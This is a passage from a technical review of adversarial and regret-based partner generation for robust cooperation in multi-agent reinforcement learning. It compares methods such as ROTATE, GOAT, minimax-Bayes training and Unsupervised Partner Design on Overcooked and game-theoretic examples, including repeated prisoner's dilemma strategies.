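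(Λ × Smax + 2 × Smin)/(Λ + 2).

Smax is the ego agent's best possible return, averaged over the two kinds of state with weights λ₁/Λ and λ₂/Λ, when its partner is the one that makes this average highest. Smin is the lowest average return to which a partner can limit the ego agent when the two kinds of state are weighted equally. The proof follows the same steps as before.

The theorem guarantees only an average, so a partner can satisfy it and still be useless in a few states. With both weights at 4 in the five-round game, Smax is 3 and Smin is negative, so the guaranteed average is below 2.4. The trigger partner averages 2.45 and would pass, although the steady partner scores higher on the objective. The theorem also doesn't establish that competence in these states helps the ego agent learn, which Wang and colleagues list as an open theoretical question.

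### Sabotage in the five-round game

ROTATE's partners almost never play S in the five-round game, unlike partners trained on regret from the starting state alone. Wang and colleagues varied the competence weights to find out how much each contributes:

| Where training measures regret and competence | Competence weights | Average probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the game | λ₁ = 3, λ₂ = 0 | 0 |
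| Throughout the game | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 5 | 0.08 |
| At the starting state only | λ = 5 | 0.21 |

The greater effect of λ₁ fits the calculation above, but the other weights also reduced sabotage somewhat, which the calculation does not predict. Agents act partly at random while they learn, so a best-response agent in training probably reaches histories that a perfect one would avoid, and a partner that sabotages there is penalized.

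### Foraging and the five kitchens

The main experiments use the five original kitchens and a sixth task, Level-Based Foraging, in which two players must find three pieces of food on a 7 × 7 grid and pick up each one together. Wang and colleagues ran every method six times per task, then tested each ego agent with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners, including self-play agents, agents trained for adversarial diversity and hand-written programs.

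They compared ROTATE with CoMeDi, PAIRED and four other methods:

- Fictitious Co-Play trains the ego agent with about 110 ordinary self-play agents, saved at different stages of their training.
- COLE trains each new policy to cooperate with the existing policies that are hardest to cooperate with.
- BRDiv trains a small pool for adversarial diversity.
- Minimax Return keeps ROTATE's alternating steps but trains partners to minimise the ego agent's return.

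Within each task, all methods except Fictitious Co-Play used the same total number of environment steps, between 240 and 440 million. The table gives average returns with the unfamiliar partners, and the foraging figures are percentages of the food collected.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | PAIRED | BRDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 77.2 |
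| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 127.1 | 85.8 | 100.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 172.7 | 186.2 | 175.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 44.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 66.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 77.7 | 50.5 | 87.2 |

ROTATE had the best average everywhere except in Asymmetric Advantages, where Minimax Return did slightly better. Some of its leads were small. When Wang and colleagues estimated how often a random ROTATE run would beat a random run of another method, the comparisons with CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and with PAIRED in Counter Circuit, were inconclusive. CoMeDi had only ten training partners because a larger pool took too long. The compute it needs grows with the square of the pool size, while ROTATE's grows in proportion to the number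 of partners.

The ego agent is still far from robust. With its worst unfamiliar partner, ROTATE's agent reached 79 per cent of the best known return in foraging, but only 34 per cent in Cramped Room and 56 per cent in its best kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages. Most of these were still the highest worst-case figures of any method.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with models that imitate the human players Carroll and colleagues recorded, and divided each score by what two copies of the model earn together. ROTATE's agent reached 84 per cent in Cramped Room, 70 in Asymmetric Advantages, 87 in Counter Circuit, 68 in Coordination Ring and 61 in Forced Coordination. CoMeDi scored slightly higher in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit but fell to 43 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages. So ROTATE's main advantage was avoiding very poor results.

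These figures and those of every other method are below 100 per cent. The model of a human did better with a copy of itself than with any of the trained agents, much as Carroll and colleagues had found with self-play agents. Their models were also poor in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, so the scores in those two kitchens are weak evidence of how the agents would do with people.

Two smaller experiments went beyond fully visible two-player tasks. In foraging with four players, two of them ego agents, ROTATE scored 0.887 and CoMeDi 0.672. When players could see only nearby squares, an agent swapped in mid-game had no useful memory of what had happened. Adding a model that estimates the full state from past observations raised ROTATE's score from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.70 for CoMeDi.

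### How much competence to demand

In every task except Asymmetric Advantages, ROTATE outperformed a version that trains partners on regret from the starting state alone, with no competence term. But adding a competence term for the starting state narrowed the gap in four of the six tasks, so much of the benefit in these benchmarks seems to come from requiring any competence at all. The argument for requiring it in every state depends more on the five-round game, which Wang and colleagues designed to make sabotage easy.

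Higher competence weights tended to raise the ego agent's return with its training partners by making those partners more cooperative, but they did not always help with unfamiliar partners. Intermediate weights gave the best results in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, which suggests that higher weights made the training partners there too cooperative to expose the ego agent's weaknesses. Higher weights worked best in the other three tasks.

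The final weights varied accordingly, with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4 in Counter Circuit and both at 10, the top of the range searched, in Coordination Ring. At a weight of 10, a partner is penalized eleven times as much for each point of return lost with the best-response agent as it is rewarded for each point the ego agent loses, so it is only slightly adversarial. A trainer who does not know the eventual partners has to choose these weights by testing on substitutes, so the weights may not suit deployment.

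### When the best response is only an estimate

Both theorems assume that the partner maximises its objective and that regret is computed from an exact best response, but neither assumption holds in training. In foraging, two of the 30 partners in a ROTATE buffer had become idle. Since every piece of food needs both players, these partners were blockers, and the ego agent could learn nothing from games with them.

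Wang and colleagues checked the best-response agents for ten partners by training new ones with twice the budget. The average difference was close to zero, but individual errors in Counter Circuit were large. For one partner, the new agents averaged 136.8 where the original had earned 113.4. For another, they averaged 149.3 against the original's 178.4, so the extra training failed to find a response as good as the original. The regret that ROTATE measures in this kitchen peaks at 25 to 50 points in each round of training, so these errors of 23 and 29 points can be about as large as the regret.

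In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth round of training. True regret cannot be negative, so the best-response agent must have done worse with the partner than the ego agent did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the ego agent's growing skill and partly to too little training in each round. The proofs rely on regret never being negative, so the guarantees do not hold for these estimates.

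The partners in Counter Circuit were more reassuring. Replays of representative partners showed no blocking or hoarding. They did show seven conventions, including passing onions over the counter, always walking clockwise and doing the whole job alone. Wang and colleagues also tested for handshakes by replacing some of the best-response agent's moves with random ones. The average return was 140.6 with no random moves, 140.4 when 10 per cent were random and 102.3 when half were. If the partners typically ruined a game after one wrong move at a set early moment, 10 per cent random moves would have lowered the average return by about 12 points. The test could have missed handshakes that allow a second attempt.

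### Competence compared with rationality

Neither requirement implies the other, as four partners from earlier examples show:

| Partner | Rational? | Best possible return with it |
|---|---|---|
| An idle chef in Forced Coordination | Yes | 0, the minimum |
| The trigger partner in the five-round game | Yes | 5 from the start, −1 after a wrong opening |
| C in the game where a match on C or D pays 0.9 and E always pays 1 | No | 0.9, where 1 is the maximum |
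| Y in the 5-5-1-0 matrix | No | 1, where 5 is the maximum |

Requiring competence is a safer protection against degenerate equilibria than requiring rationality. Even the stricter, fully mixed version of rationality can allow a chef to stay idle, but an idle chef is incompetent regardless of which policy would make its idleness rational. The trigger partner meets both requirements when judged from the starting state, and ROTATE discourages it only by extending the competence requirement to states that the ego agent reaches.

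A competent partner can also give the ego agent useful practice that a rationality constraint would rule out. In the 0.9 game, Lauffer and colleagues' constraint makes the partner always play E, so the ego agent never learns to mix A and B. If the ego agent already mixes them equally, the objective in Theorem 1 gives C a score of 0.45 + 0.9λ and E a score of λ. For any λ below 4.5, the partner therefore keeps playing C or D, which gives the ego agent a reason to keep mixing A and B equally.

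Requiring rationality has the advantage of needing no threshold. It excludes Y because X always gives the partner a higher reward, while requiring competence excludes Y only if the threshold K is above 1. A threshold also doesn't distinguish weak partners from saboteurs. In Counter Circuit, the best known return with an unfamiliar partner ranged from 90.0, with a program that only plates and delivers soups, to 213.1, with a self-play agent. Requiring half of the higher return would exclude the program, which has limited skills but isn't sabotaging the task. Setting K below 90 would admit it, but would also admit a skilled partner that deliberately wastes more than half of its time.

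Wang and colleagues discuss the rationality constraint but did not use rational policy gradient as a baseline, so their results do not show which requirement produces the better ego agent.

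## Restricting the pool from which the adversary draws partners

A trainer can also prevent sabotage by having the adversary choose the ego agent's practice partners from a fixed pool instead of learning its own behaviour. If no partner in the pool blocks the plates or ruins a game after a wrong opening, the adversary cannot introduce that behaviour, whatever its objective. But the ego agent never practises with partners outside the pool. Wang and colleagues criticise fixed pools for this reason, and ROTATE keeps generating new partners instead.

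### Searching a frozen model of cooperative play

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) builds the pool with a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained here to imitate cooperative play. The training data are 100,000 games between members of a Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), a group of agents rewarded during training for varied behaviour as well as high scores. The encoder compresses a game into 16 numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder predicts a player's actions one at a time from this vector and the history so far. Training keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so drawing 16 random numbers from that distribution and decoding them creates a new partner.

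An earlier method, GAMMA, trains the ego agent with partners drawn at random in this way. Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), freezes the decoder and adds an adversary that searches for difficult partners:

1. The algorithm draws a random latent vector.
2. The adversary, a small network, changes it into another vector.
3. The frozen decoder turns the new vector into a partner.
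4. The partner plays some games with a copy of itself and others with the ego agent.
5. The adversary learns to widen the gap between the two returns, and the ego agent learns to raise its own return.

The gap estimates regret using the partner's self-play return in place of the best possible return. It never exceeds the true regret but can be far below it. A chef that only plates and delivers soups earns nothing with a copy of itself, because neither fills a pot. Its estimated regret is therefore never positive, however badly the ego agent works with it, so the adversary has no reason to choose it. A blocker has an estimated regret of zero because it earns the minimum return both with a copy of itself and with the ego agent.

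Maximising self-play return minus cross-play return also taught earlier agents to use handshakes, so the frozen decoder has to prevent conditional sabotage. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a model trained only on cooperative play cannot produce such sabotage. Freezing the decoder stops it from learning sabotage later, but cannot remove bad behaviour it already produces for some latent vectors. When Chaudhary and colleagues trained the adversary to minimise the ego agent's return instead of maximising regret, it found a partner that stood still in a corner without trying to cooperate. That adversary stayed mostly in one region of the latent space, while the regret-maximising adversary moved between regions during training. The ego agent trained with the regret objective also did better with a model of human play, so GOAT needs both the frozen decoder and the regret objective.

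### GOAT in a matrix game and with people

Chaudhary and colleagues first tested GOAT in a one-step matrix game with several groups of matching actions, each worth a different reward. Self-play, MEP and another method that rewards diversity converged on only some of the groups. CoMeDi found them all but gave roughly equal probability to every group except the best. GOAT also covered every group, and it gave less probability to those with low rewards. However, its generative model was trained on eight CoMeDi policies, so CoMeDi had already found the groups.

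The Overcooked experiments concentrated on Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, where chefs can make soup from onions or tomatoes. With a model of human play as the partner, GOAT learned faster and reached higher scores than four other methods in both kitchens. Forty people recruited online then played six games each, one with each type of agent. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or MEP, perhaps because all three were close to the best possible score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT beat the previous best method by 38 per cent.

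This result is less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the comparison with CoMeDi has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Each agent played at most 40 games, and with so few games a t-test can give such a value only if the averages are hundreds of standard deviations apart. The tests may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent. The 38 per cent gain is still encouraging, but it was measured in only one kitchen.

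### A worst-case distribution over known partners

If the pool is a finite list, the adversary can simply choose how often each partner appears. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, call their version of this a minimax-Bayes approach, because the adversary chooses the prior, the probability distribution β over partners. The ego agent's expected return is

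U(π, β) = Σ β(σ) U(π, σ),

summed over the partners σ in the pool, and the training game is

max over π of min over β of U(π, β).

This game has a value, meaning that the result is the same whichever player commits first. In a game with finitely many states and actions and a fixed length, the ego agent has finitely many deterministic policies, and any random policy is equivalent to drawing one of them before play begins. The expected return is then linear in the probabilities of these policies and linear in β, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies.

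Villin and colleagues also allow games between two copies of the ego agent, which this argument does not cover. In the two-object task, both deterministic policies score 0 with a copy of themselves, but a policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 1/2, so its return is not an average of theirs. During training, Villin and colleagues approximate the single-agent case by using an earlier version of the ego agent as the second copy.

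The solution guarantees that the ego agent earns at least the value of the game under every distribution over the pool, including one that always presents the hardest partner. Training with equal probabilities does not guarantee this. In the three-column game, for example, the pool might contain two partners that always play C and one that always plays D. If all three appear equally often, the best policy is always to play A, which averages 2/3 but earns 0 with the partner that plays D. The maximin policy mixes A and B equally and earns 1/2 on average with each partner.

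### One blocker in the pool

Adding one partner that always plays E removes this benefit. The adversary chooses that partner with probability 1, and the game ends in the same degenerate equilibrium as plain adversarial training. Fixing the pool in advance therefore doesn't prevent this equilibrium if the pool includes even one blocker.

Villin and colleagues offer two remedies. In one, the adversary chooses β to maximise average regret, so it ignores the E partner and the ego agent still learns to mix A and B equally. However, the trainer must estimate a best response to every partner in the pool.

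The other remedy keeps the return objective and assumes that the pool is "non-degenerative", meaning that for every partner there are at least two ego policies with different returns. This rules out exact blockers but allows partners that are nearly as bad. Suppose the pool contains C, D and the earlier partner that plays E 99 per cent of the time and C slightly more often than D. Always playing A with this partner earns 0.002 more than always playing B, so the pool is non-degenerative. But the adversary still chooses this partner every time, and the only maximin policy is always to play A. For this tiny gain, the ego agent gives up a guarantee of 1/2 with C and D and gets 0 against D. The regret version would ignore the near-blocker, since its regret is at most 0.002.

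### The prisoner's dilemma and Collaborative Cooking

Villin and colleagues observed a similar side effect in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The ego agent's return is its own score, not a shared reward. The training pool had nine hand-written strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and the test pool had 512 random variations on them.

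| Training distribution | Training pool: average return | Training pool: worst return | Training pool: worst regret | Test pool: average return | Test pool: worst return | Test pool: worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Maximises regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
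| Self-play only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

In training, each method scored best on the measure it optimised. The agent in the first row defected heavily and earned 3 in its worst case, the most anyone can get from an opponent that always defects. Two copies that always defect get 3 each, while two that cooperate would get 12 each, and the difference matches the worst regret of 9.00. The adversary had presented the pure defector so persistently that the agent never learned how to respond to a cooperative opponent. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have had the same worst-case return with much less regret.

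They also tested the method in Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which chefs make tomato soup and each sees only part of the kitchen. They trained ten partners in small groups, varying how much each valued the other player's reward and how averse it was to penalties. A second set of ten, trained the same way from a different random seed, served as unfamiliar partners. A third set came ready-made from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests. The table gives returns averaged over two kitchens and three training runs.

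| Training distribution | Training pool: average | Training pool: worst | Unfamiliar pool: average | Unfamiliar pool: worst | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Maximises regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Uniform | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Self-play only | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

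The theory does not explain why the worst-case distribution also gave a higher average return on the training pool. A true best response to the uniform distribution has the highest possible average on that pool by definition, so the agent in the third row had not finished learning. In one of the kitchens, its return with at least one partner stayed close to zero. Concentrating on difficult partners seems to have sped up learning as well as making the agent more robust.

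The regret version did worse than the return version on all six measures in the table, possibly because its best-response estimates were poor. This does not settle which objective is safer, because Villin and colleagues did not test the return version in the case where it fails. They trained their partners to cook and assumed that none was a blocker.

### Partners made from the ego agent

The method in Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, needs neither recordings nor a list of trained partners. It makes each partner by mixing the ego agent's current policy with random actions:

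partner = ε × random policy + (1 − ε) × ego policy.

An older method, E3T, uses a fixed ε that the trainer has to choose for each kitchen. Unsupervised Partner Design (UPD) draws a new ε for each partner, from 0 (a copy of the ego agent) to 1 (a completely random partner). It also gives some random policies a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left.

UPD then runs ten games between the ego agent and each candidate and calculates the variance of the returns. It keeps the candidates with the highest variance, and the ego agent trains with those until the next selection. The reasoning is that the ego agent learns little from a partner with whom it always fails or always succeeds. If every return is either 0 or some maximum, the variance is greatest when half the games succeed. A blocker holds the return at the minimum in every game, so the variance is zero and UPD discards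 it.

Variance is cheap to measure because it needs no best response, but it is a poor guide to how much the ego agent can improve. The table compares the three selection criteria in the three-column game, for an ego agent that plays A 90 per cent of the time:

| Partner | Ego agent's return | Regret | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Always D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Always E | −1 | 0 | 0 |
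| Tosses a coin between C and E | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The ego agent can gain nine times as much with D as with C, but the variance is the same. The coin-tossing partner produces by far the highest variance because its luck causes most of the variation, but the ego agent can gain only 0.05 with it. If the ego agent always played A, its variance with D would be zero, although D is the partner it would most need to practise with.

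In practice, the selection step contributed less than the variety of partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained six agents per method and tested them with four to nine unfamiliar partners per kitchen, including hand-written programs, agents trained to be incompatible with one another, and partners that acted at random or stood still:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | E3T | UPD without selection | UPD |
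|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 64.0 | 44.2 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 106.9 | 108.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 64.4 | 68.6 | 136.2 | 127.9 | 164.0 | 181.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 25.2 | 48.2 | 40.3 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 14.5 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 33.4 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 40.4 | 45.2 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

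UPD kept about three quarters of its gain over E3T when partners were picked at random instead of by variance. Selecting by variance made a clear difference only in Asymmetric Advantages. Without the action preferences, the average fell to 85.6.

Twelve people also played 144 games in three kitchens with self-play, MEP, E3T and UPD agents. UPD agents earned significantly higher returns than the others, and the players found them more adaptive and less frustrating. MEP and E3T ranked differently with people than with artificial partners, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues take as a warning against relying on artificial partners alone. They presented a later version, with added tests in Level-Based Foraging, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

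### Varying the kitchen as well

UPD can also choose kitchens and partners together. Randomly generated kitchens can be impossible to cook in, and their returns vary in scale, so this version divides the variance by the square of the average return. This favours much harder pairings, and near-blockers score highest provided the ego agent succeeds at least once. For example, if a pair delivers one soup or none in each game, a pairing scores 9 if it succeeds in one game out of ten, 1 if it succeeds in half, and 0.11 if it succeeds in nine out of ten. If the ego agent never succeeds, the score is zero divided by zero, which the program has to handle separately.

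The combined method still did better than the other methods on small versions of the kitchens from *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. It averaged 58.9, compared with 49.9 for random kitchens and partners and 44.0 for kitchens chosen by learnability with E3T partners, but it scored only 17.1 in Forced Coordination.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also changes the training conditions, by barring certain states. It is only loosely related to the methods above because it does not restrict the pool of partners.

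### Whether the pool covers the partners that matter

Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to unfamiliar partners who are close enough to someone in the pool. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences between their action probabilities in each state and taking the largest total. If every new partner is within ε of a partner in the pool, the worst-case return falls by less than

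ε × T² × r/2,

where T is the number of time steps and r is the largest reward in a single step.

This bound is too loose to be useful even in small games. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.5 and a largest reward of 5, it allows a loss of 11.25, which exceeds the agent's guaranteed return of 3. In a kitchen game of 400 steps with 20 points per soup, limiting the loss to one soup would require an ε of about 0.00001, so the pool would have to contain an almost exact copy of every partner the agent might meet.

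The cooking experiment shows that an agent can do much worse with partners less similar to those it trained with. The return-minimising agent's worst result fell from 225.3 with its training pool to 66.0 with the unfamiliar one, even though the same procedure produced both pools. Weaker partners may explain part of the drop, because the agent's worst-case regret hardly changed (266.0 and 266.4). With the Melting Pot partners, its worst result was 224.9. These figures come from one training pool and one unfamiliar pool, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary with other pools.

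A large pool can also leave out whole parts of the task. *PopGen* (2026) counts what agents do in Overcooked and finds that the pools produced by self-play and Fictitious Co-Play consist mostly of agents that fetch onions. Ego agents trained by these methods, and by MEP, almost never put an onion in the pot. Reweighting such a pool would not help, because reweighting onion fetchers cannot produce a partner with a different role. GOAT's decoder can blend the styles in its recordings but has no examples of any others.

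UPD's pool has a different gap. If a chef has only learned to walk clockwise round Coordination Ring, UPD can use its policy to generate clumsy clockwise partners and partners that drift anticlockwise, but not a skilled anticlockwise cook. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that their generator mainly captures differences in competence and simple action preferences. But they also found that the selected partners favoured one direction for a while and then the other, which may break up some of the ego agent's habits.

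Testing agents with partners from other pools gives more direct evidence of missing partners. Loo and colleagues trained ego agents on pools from CoMeDi, from XPM-WM and from LIPO, another method that minimises cross-play returns, and then tested each agent with new partners from all three methods. The agents trained on LIPO and CoMeDi pools delivered fewer soups with XPM-WM partners than with LIPO or CoMeDi partners, even though both methods are designed to produce diverse partners.

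A richer pool does not help in every kitchen either. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that a simpler agent, trained directly on a population of partners, did better than GAMMA in Forced Coordination. Fictitious Co-Play had the highest average in that kitchen in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' tests. Each chef there depends on the other for every soup, so practice with many clumsy or unusual partners may hurt performance more than it helps.

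All these results depend on which partners the testers choose. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 72.1 in Counter Circuit in the ROTATE experiments and 14.4 in the UPD experiments. Differences in training may explain some of the gap, but the UPD tests also included partners that stood still or moved at random. Other tests exclude useless partners on purpose. *CooT* (2025) divides an agent's return with each partner by the best possible return with that partner, and leaves out partners for whom the best is zero. This is a sensible way to measure cooperation, since no agent could have done better with those partners, but a high score doesn't show whether blockers disrupted the agent's training.

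## Partners with interests of their own

Outside team tasks, agents rarely receive the same reward, and a partner that makes the ego agent fail may gain or lose by doing so. Let U₁(π, σ) be the ego agent's expected return and U₂(π, σ) its partner's. The minmax value measures how much harm the partner can do:

v = min over σ of max over π of U₁(π, σ).

Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, describes a player's minmax value, v, as the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold that player. In a finite two-player game, v equals the highest payoff the ego agent can guarantee itself, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

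Let m now be the lowest payoff the ego agent can receive in the game. A blocker exists exactly when v = m, and a degenerate equilibrium is possible only if v is at most m + ε. When v is well above m, every partner leaves the ego agent at least one policy that earns v or more, so an agent that earns less than v can still improve by learning a better policy.

### Chicken

The game of chicken is usually told as a story about two drivers heading towards each other. Lauffer and colleagues use these payoffs, with the ego agent's listed first:

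| | Partner plays C (yields) | Partner plays D (drives on) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A (yields)** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ego agent plays B (drives on)** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The lowest payoff is −10, but the partner cannot force it, because a crash requires both to drive on. If the partner plays D, the ego agent can yield and lose only 1, so v = −1. D also provides a strong learning signal. An ego agent that yields with probability p has an expected payoff of 9p − 10 against D, so the derivative with respect to p is 9.

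In this game, both plain adversarial training and AT-RPG produced a partner that always played D and an ego agent that learned to yield. The rationality constraint allows D because it is the partner's best response to an ego agent that yields, with a reward of 1 compared with 0 for C. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium of the real game as well as of the training game. Early in training, however, the partner may act against its own interest, because D gives it less reward than C until the ego agent yields at least 90 per cent of the time.

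The ego agent ends up with a safe policy that other drivers can exploit. It earns 0 with a partner that yields, when it could earn 1 by driving on, and it loses 1 to any driver who has noticed that it tends to yield.

Conflicting interests do not always rule out blockers. Lauffer and colleagues also tested this game:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
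| **Ego agent plays B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

The ego agent prefers the equilibrium at A and C, and its partner prefers the one at B and D. But E still gives the ego agent −1 whatever it does, so v = m, and plain adversarial training ended at E. Under AT-RPG, the partner mixed C and D equally. This mixture of the two hurts the ego agent most, because it gives the ego agent 1.5 from either action. The robustness lowers the ego agent's payoff, which would be 3 or 2 at the two equilibria of the real game.

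PAIRED also ended at E, which is harder to explain because E causes no regret. If the protagonist plays A with probability p and the antagonist with probability q, the adversary's estimated regret is 2(q − p) from C, 2(p − q) from D and 0 from E. E can therefore only tie with C and D, and only when p = q. Perhaps the two agents became alike during training, and E then gave them no incentive to diverge. PAIRED-RPG converged to one of the two equilibria.

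### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the action that harms the ego agent is also the one its partner prefers. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give the conventional payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ego agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

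An adversary always defects, because this lowers the ego agent's payoff by 3 or 4 points. The ego agent then gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it learns to defect, which is the best response. Its minmax value is 1, above the lowest payoff of 0, so this is not a degenerate equilibrium. However, both players earn 1 when they could earn 3 each by cooperating.

The earlier remedies do not help in a single round. Defecting is the partner's best response to every ego policy, so it satisfies the rationality constraint. It is also the ego agent's best response to every partner, so an agent that always defects has no regret. Training with friendlier partners would still teach the agent to defect, because defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 3. Self-interested players have a reason to cooperate only if their choices affect later rounds, and even then training can fail to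 produce cooperation. The return-minimising agent that Villin and colleagues trained in a three-round version defected heavily.

### Punishment in repeated games

Suppose the players meet repeatedly and discount future rewards by a factor δ per round. A partner that plays grim trigger cooperates until the ego agent defects, then defects forever. Always cooperating with this partner is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. The partner's ability to hold the ego agent to 1 now supports cooperation, because the partner uses it only after a defection.

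Folk theorems generalise this example. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that if two players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs above their minmax values can arise in a perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which the players would have an incentive to carry out their threats. That incentive is easy to arrange in the prisoner's dilemma because the minmax payoffs are the result of an equilibrium of a single round (Manea, 2016, *Repeated Games*). Where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, players need a reason to do it, such as a rule that restarts the punishment whenever someone fails to take part.

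Threats can also sustain poor outcomes, even when the reward is shared. In the H-T-S game, an S from either player gives both −1. Suppose one player always plays H and the other always plays T, which gives both 0, and after any departure both play S for two rounds. A player that switches to match the other gains 1 once, then loses 1 in each of the next two rounds. Switching lowers its total discounted reward if δ + δ² exceeds 1, so the pair can stay at 0 forever if the discount factor δ is above about 0.62. The threat is credible because neither player can get more than −1 while the other plays S.

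A folk theorem shows which payoffs can be stable but does not predict which ones learning agents will reach.

### Fixing the other player's score

Under grim trigger, the ego agent's choices still affect its payoff. Press and Dyson found strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that remove even this influence in the long run. One player can fix the other's long-run average anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever the other does, while remembering only the last round. The formulas in their paper give the following strategy for fixing the ego agent's average at 2:

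| Last round | Ego agent's payoff | Probability that the partner cooperates next | Change from the partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| Only the ego agent cooperated | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change equals (2 − the ego agent's payoff)/4. The partner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so over a long game the changes must average zero and the ego agent's payoff must average 2. Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants and covers the whole family of strategies.

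An ego agent averages 2 with this partner whether it always cooperates or always defects. The partner's own average is 3.67 with the cooperator and 0.75 with the defector, since no player can fix its own score. Press and Dyson also prove that neither a longer memory nor rapid changes of strategy help the ego agent escape this fixed average.

A learning agent gets almost as little information from this partner as from a blocker. The changes in the table add up to the partner's final probability of cooperating minus its initial one, so the total payoffs of any two ego policies differ by at most 2 points, however long the game lasts. The equilibrium is not degenerate, though, because an average of 2 is well above the game's minimum. A minmax value above the minimum protects the ego agent from the lowest payoffs, but a partner can still give it almost nothing to learn.

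Other strategies in the family link the two players' scores. An extortionate partner with a factor of 3 ensures that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the ego agent's. The ego agent does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 and its partner about 3.73. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that improved its score in small steps against a partner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to the partner's 3.94. The learning signal here is clear, but following it leads the ego agent to accept an unfair split. Refusing to cooperate would lower both players' scores, and would help the ego agent only if the partner responded by offering better terms.

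These strategies also work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which computer players controlled human players' rewards, and more than half of the extortionate ones eventually averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation gives. However, according to the summary in *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze found the strategies generally unstable in evolving populations. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse settings.

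### Learning to hunt the stag

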